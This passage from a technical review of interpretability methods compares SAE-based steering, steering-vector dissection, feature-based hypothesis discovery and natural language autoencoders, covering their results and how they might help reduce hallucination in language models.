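The first term is the direction that raises feature j fastest, according to the linear model. The second term reduces the changes that tend to come with any steering, such as more activity in features that fire all the time, but it doesn't remove side effects specific to the target. If text about weddings usually mentions love, a vector for weddings will still tend to raise features for both.

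SAE-TS outperformed the other methods by the most when steering towards London, scoring 0.538 compared with 0.048 for the mean difference and 0.006 for the SAE feature. At strengths well above the best one, the model wrote only about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. The mean difference did slightly better than SAE-TS for Christianity and about as well for conspiracy theories, and it sometimes did better in the larger Gemma 2 9B.

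SAE-TS can only target an effect that has its own feature in the dictionary, so it is hard to use for factual accuracy, which would need a feature that is active on correct statements about any subject. The measurement could still be useful for mean-difference steering. It might show that the vector mainly adds hedging phrases or makes the model give fewer dates, but it can't show whether the remaining dates are right.

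### Splitting a mean difference into parts

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) train a new SAE on activation differences, a method they call Steering Vector Dissection. This makes a mean-difference vector more similar to the SAE's training data. A direction that reduces guessing can then have its own feature, so representing it doesn't require a negative activation.

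One test compared PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, with Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The researchers recorded the activation for every token of the answers and matched each biomedical activation with the most similar general one. Subtracting one from the other should mostly remove information about the word itself and leave the difference in context. They then trained an SAE on these differences, with only 16 entries, about four of which were active at a time.

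Hiramatsu and colleagues labelled each of the 16 directions by steering with it and having a language model describe how the answers changed. They kept a direction only if its description was relevant to biomedicine, predicted the direction's effect on new instructions, and didn't duplicate another description. In the 20th layer of Qwen2.5 7B, they kept four directions, which concerned cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings, and diseases and their complications.

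They measured each direction's consistency by steering the model with it on 128 instructions and having a language model name the main concept that steering had added to each answer. The score is the average cosine similarity between embeddings of those names, so a direction scores high if it adds much the same concept every time. The table also gives scores for two controls that went through the same filter. One replaces the SAE's directions with 16 randomly chosen activation differences. The other uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors. The number of directions that passed the filter is in brackets.

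| Model and layer | Mean difference | SAE | Random differences | Singular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.209 (3) | 0.396 (4) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.187 (2) | 0.452 (3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.249 (1) | 0.554 (5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.389 (2) | 0.325 (1) |

The SAE directions scored between 1.6 and 2.8 times as high as the mean difference. Some of this comes from the filter, because randomly chosen differences that passed it also beat the mean difference in three of the four settings. In the last setting they came close to the SAE. The SAE's clearer advantage over random choice is that it produced 14 usable directions compared with 8. Singular vectors were more consistent than the SAE directions in three of the four settings, so this test gives little reason to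 prefer an SAE to the simpler method.

The mean difference's low score isn't necessarily a fault, because a vector for biomedicine in general should add different concepts to different answers, and a narrower vector will be more consistent. The directions that passed the filter describe only part of the mean difference. Across all settings, the SAEs rebuilt the mean differences with an average cosine of 0.96, but this used between 9 and 14 of the 16 entries, including many that had failed the filter.

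With a different random seed, the SAE found mostly similar concepts, but one new direction in Qwen had the description "fabricated factual details". This direction would interest anyone trying to reduce hallucination, but the first run hadn't found it. The steering vector was also 80% as long as a typical activation, so the false details may have come from such a large disturbance to the model. Hiramatsu and colleagues didn't test whether subtracting the direction makes answers more accurate. Using the method for that purpose would require training the SAE on differences between true and false answers, and an SAE needs many more examples than a mean difference does.

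### Using features to discover unknown causes

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful when researchers don't know in advance which concept they are looking for. In most tests where SAEs have done badly, researchers chose a concept first and then tried to detect it or steer towards it. Other methods do this well. A classifier that reads the activations directly can also use the information an SAE loses in reconstruction. But those methods can't list concepts nobody has thought of that might explain an outcome.

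In one example, researchers trained an SAE on news headlines, picked the features that predicted how many readers clicked, and turned the features' labels into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models. Researchers can check these hypotheses afterwards by labelling the headlines without the SAE, so an unreliable feature does less harm here than in steering, where every failure of the feature affects the output.

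The best reply comes from Jørgensen and Hansen, whose carefully selected features steered far better than those in AxBench. This suggests that poor selection caused much of the bad performance on known concepts. They also point out that prompting can seem an unfair standard, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That argument doesn't apply to the mean difference, which has no such advantage. Peng and colleagues concede part of the reply in the current version of their paper, where they accept that SAEs may also prove useful for known concepts.

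Falsehood is a known concept, so anyone with labelled answers can compute a mean difference for it, but the reasons a particular model gets things wrong are often unknown. When Xiong and colleagues searched for features that predict unfaithful answers, they found one for numbers and times that the source didn't support, a category researchers might not have thought to test. Once researchers know about this error, they can collect examples and compute a mean difference for it too. Discovering an error through a feature therefore doesn't show whether the feature or the mean difference is the better vector for steering.

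### Explanations in ordinary language

A newer way to read activations does without a fixed list of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the drawback of earlier tools, including SAEs, as that they "don't speak for themselves", since somebody still has to work out what their results mean. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation h into a written explanation z, and the second, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training minimises the average of

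‖h − R(z)‖²

The second model can rebuild the activation only if the explanation contains information about it. Both models are first trained on summaries of text, which keeps the explanations readable. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals.

The explanations often contain false details, such as the name of a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations for several nearby tokens. They could check only claims about the text. Nobody can check claims about the model's beliefs in the same way, so they recommend treating the explanations as hypotheses and testing them with other methods.

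Operators can also steer with an explanation by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the explanation mentioned a rabbit before the model had started the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the related words to match, and rebuilt an activation from each version. They then steered with

v = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

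This made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts. The operator can read exactly what the edit was meant to change, which isn't possible with an ordinary mean difference. But the difference between the two explanations may affect the second model in ways a person wouldn't expect from reading them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't test whether such edits make answers more factual. If an explanation showed that a model was about to name Sydney as the capital of Australia, an operator could change "Sydney" to "Canberra" in the explanation and steer with the difference, but only if they already knew the correct answer.
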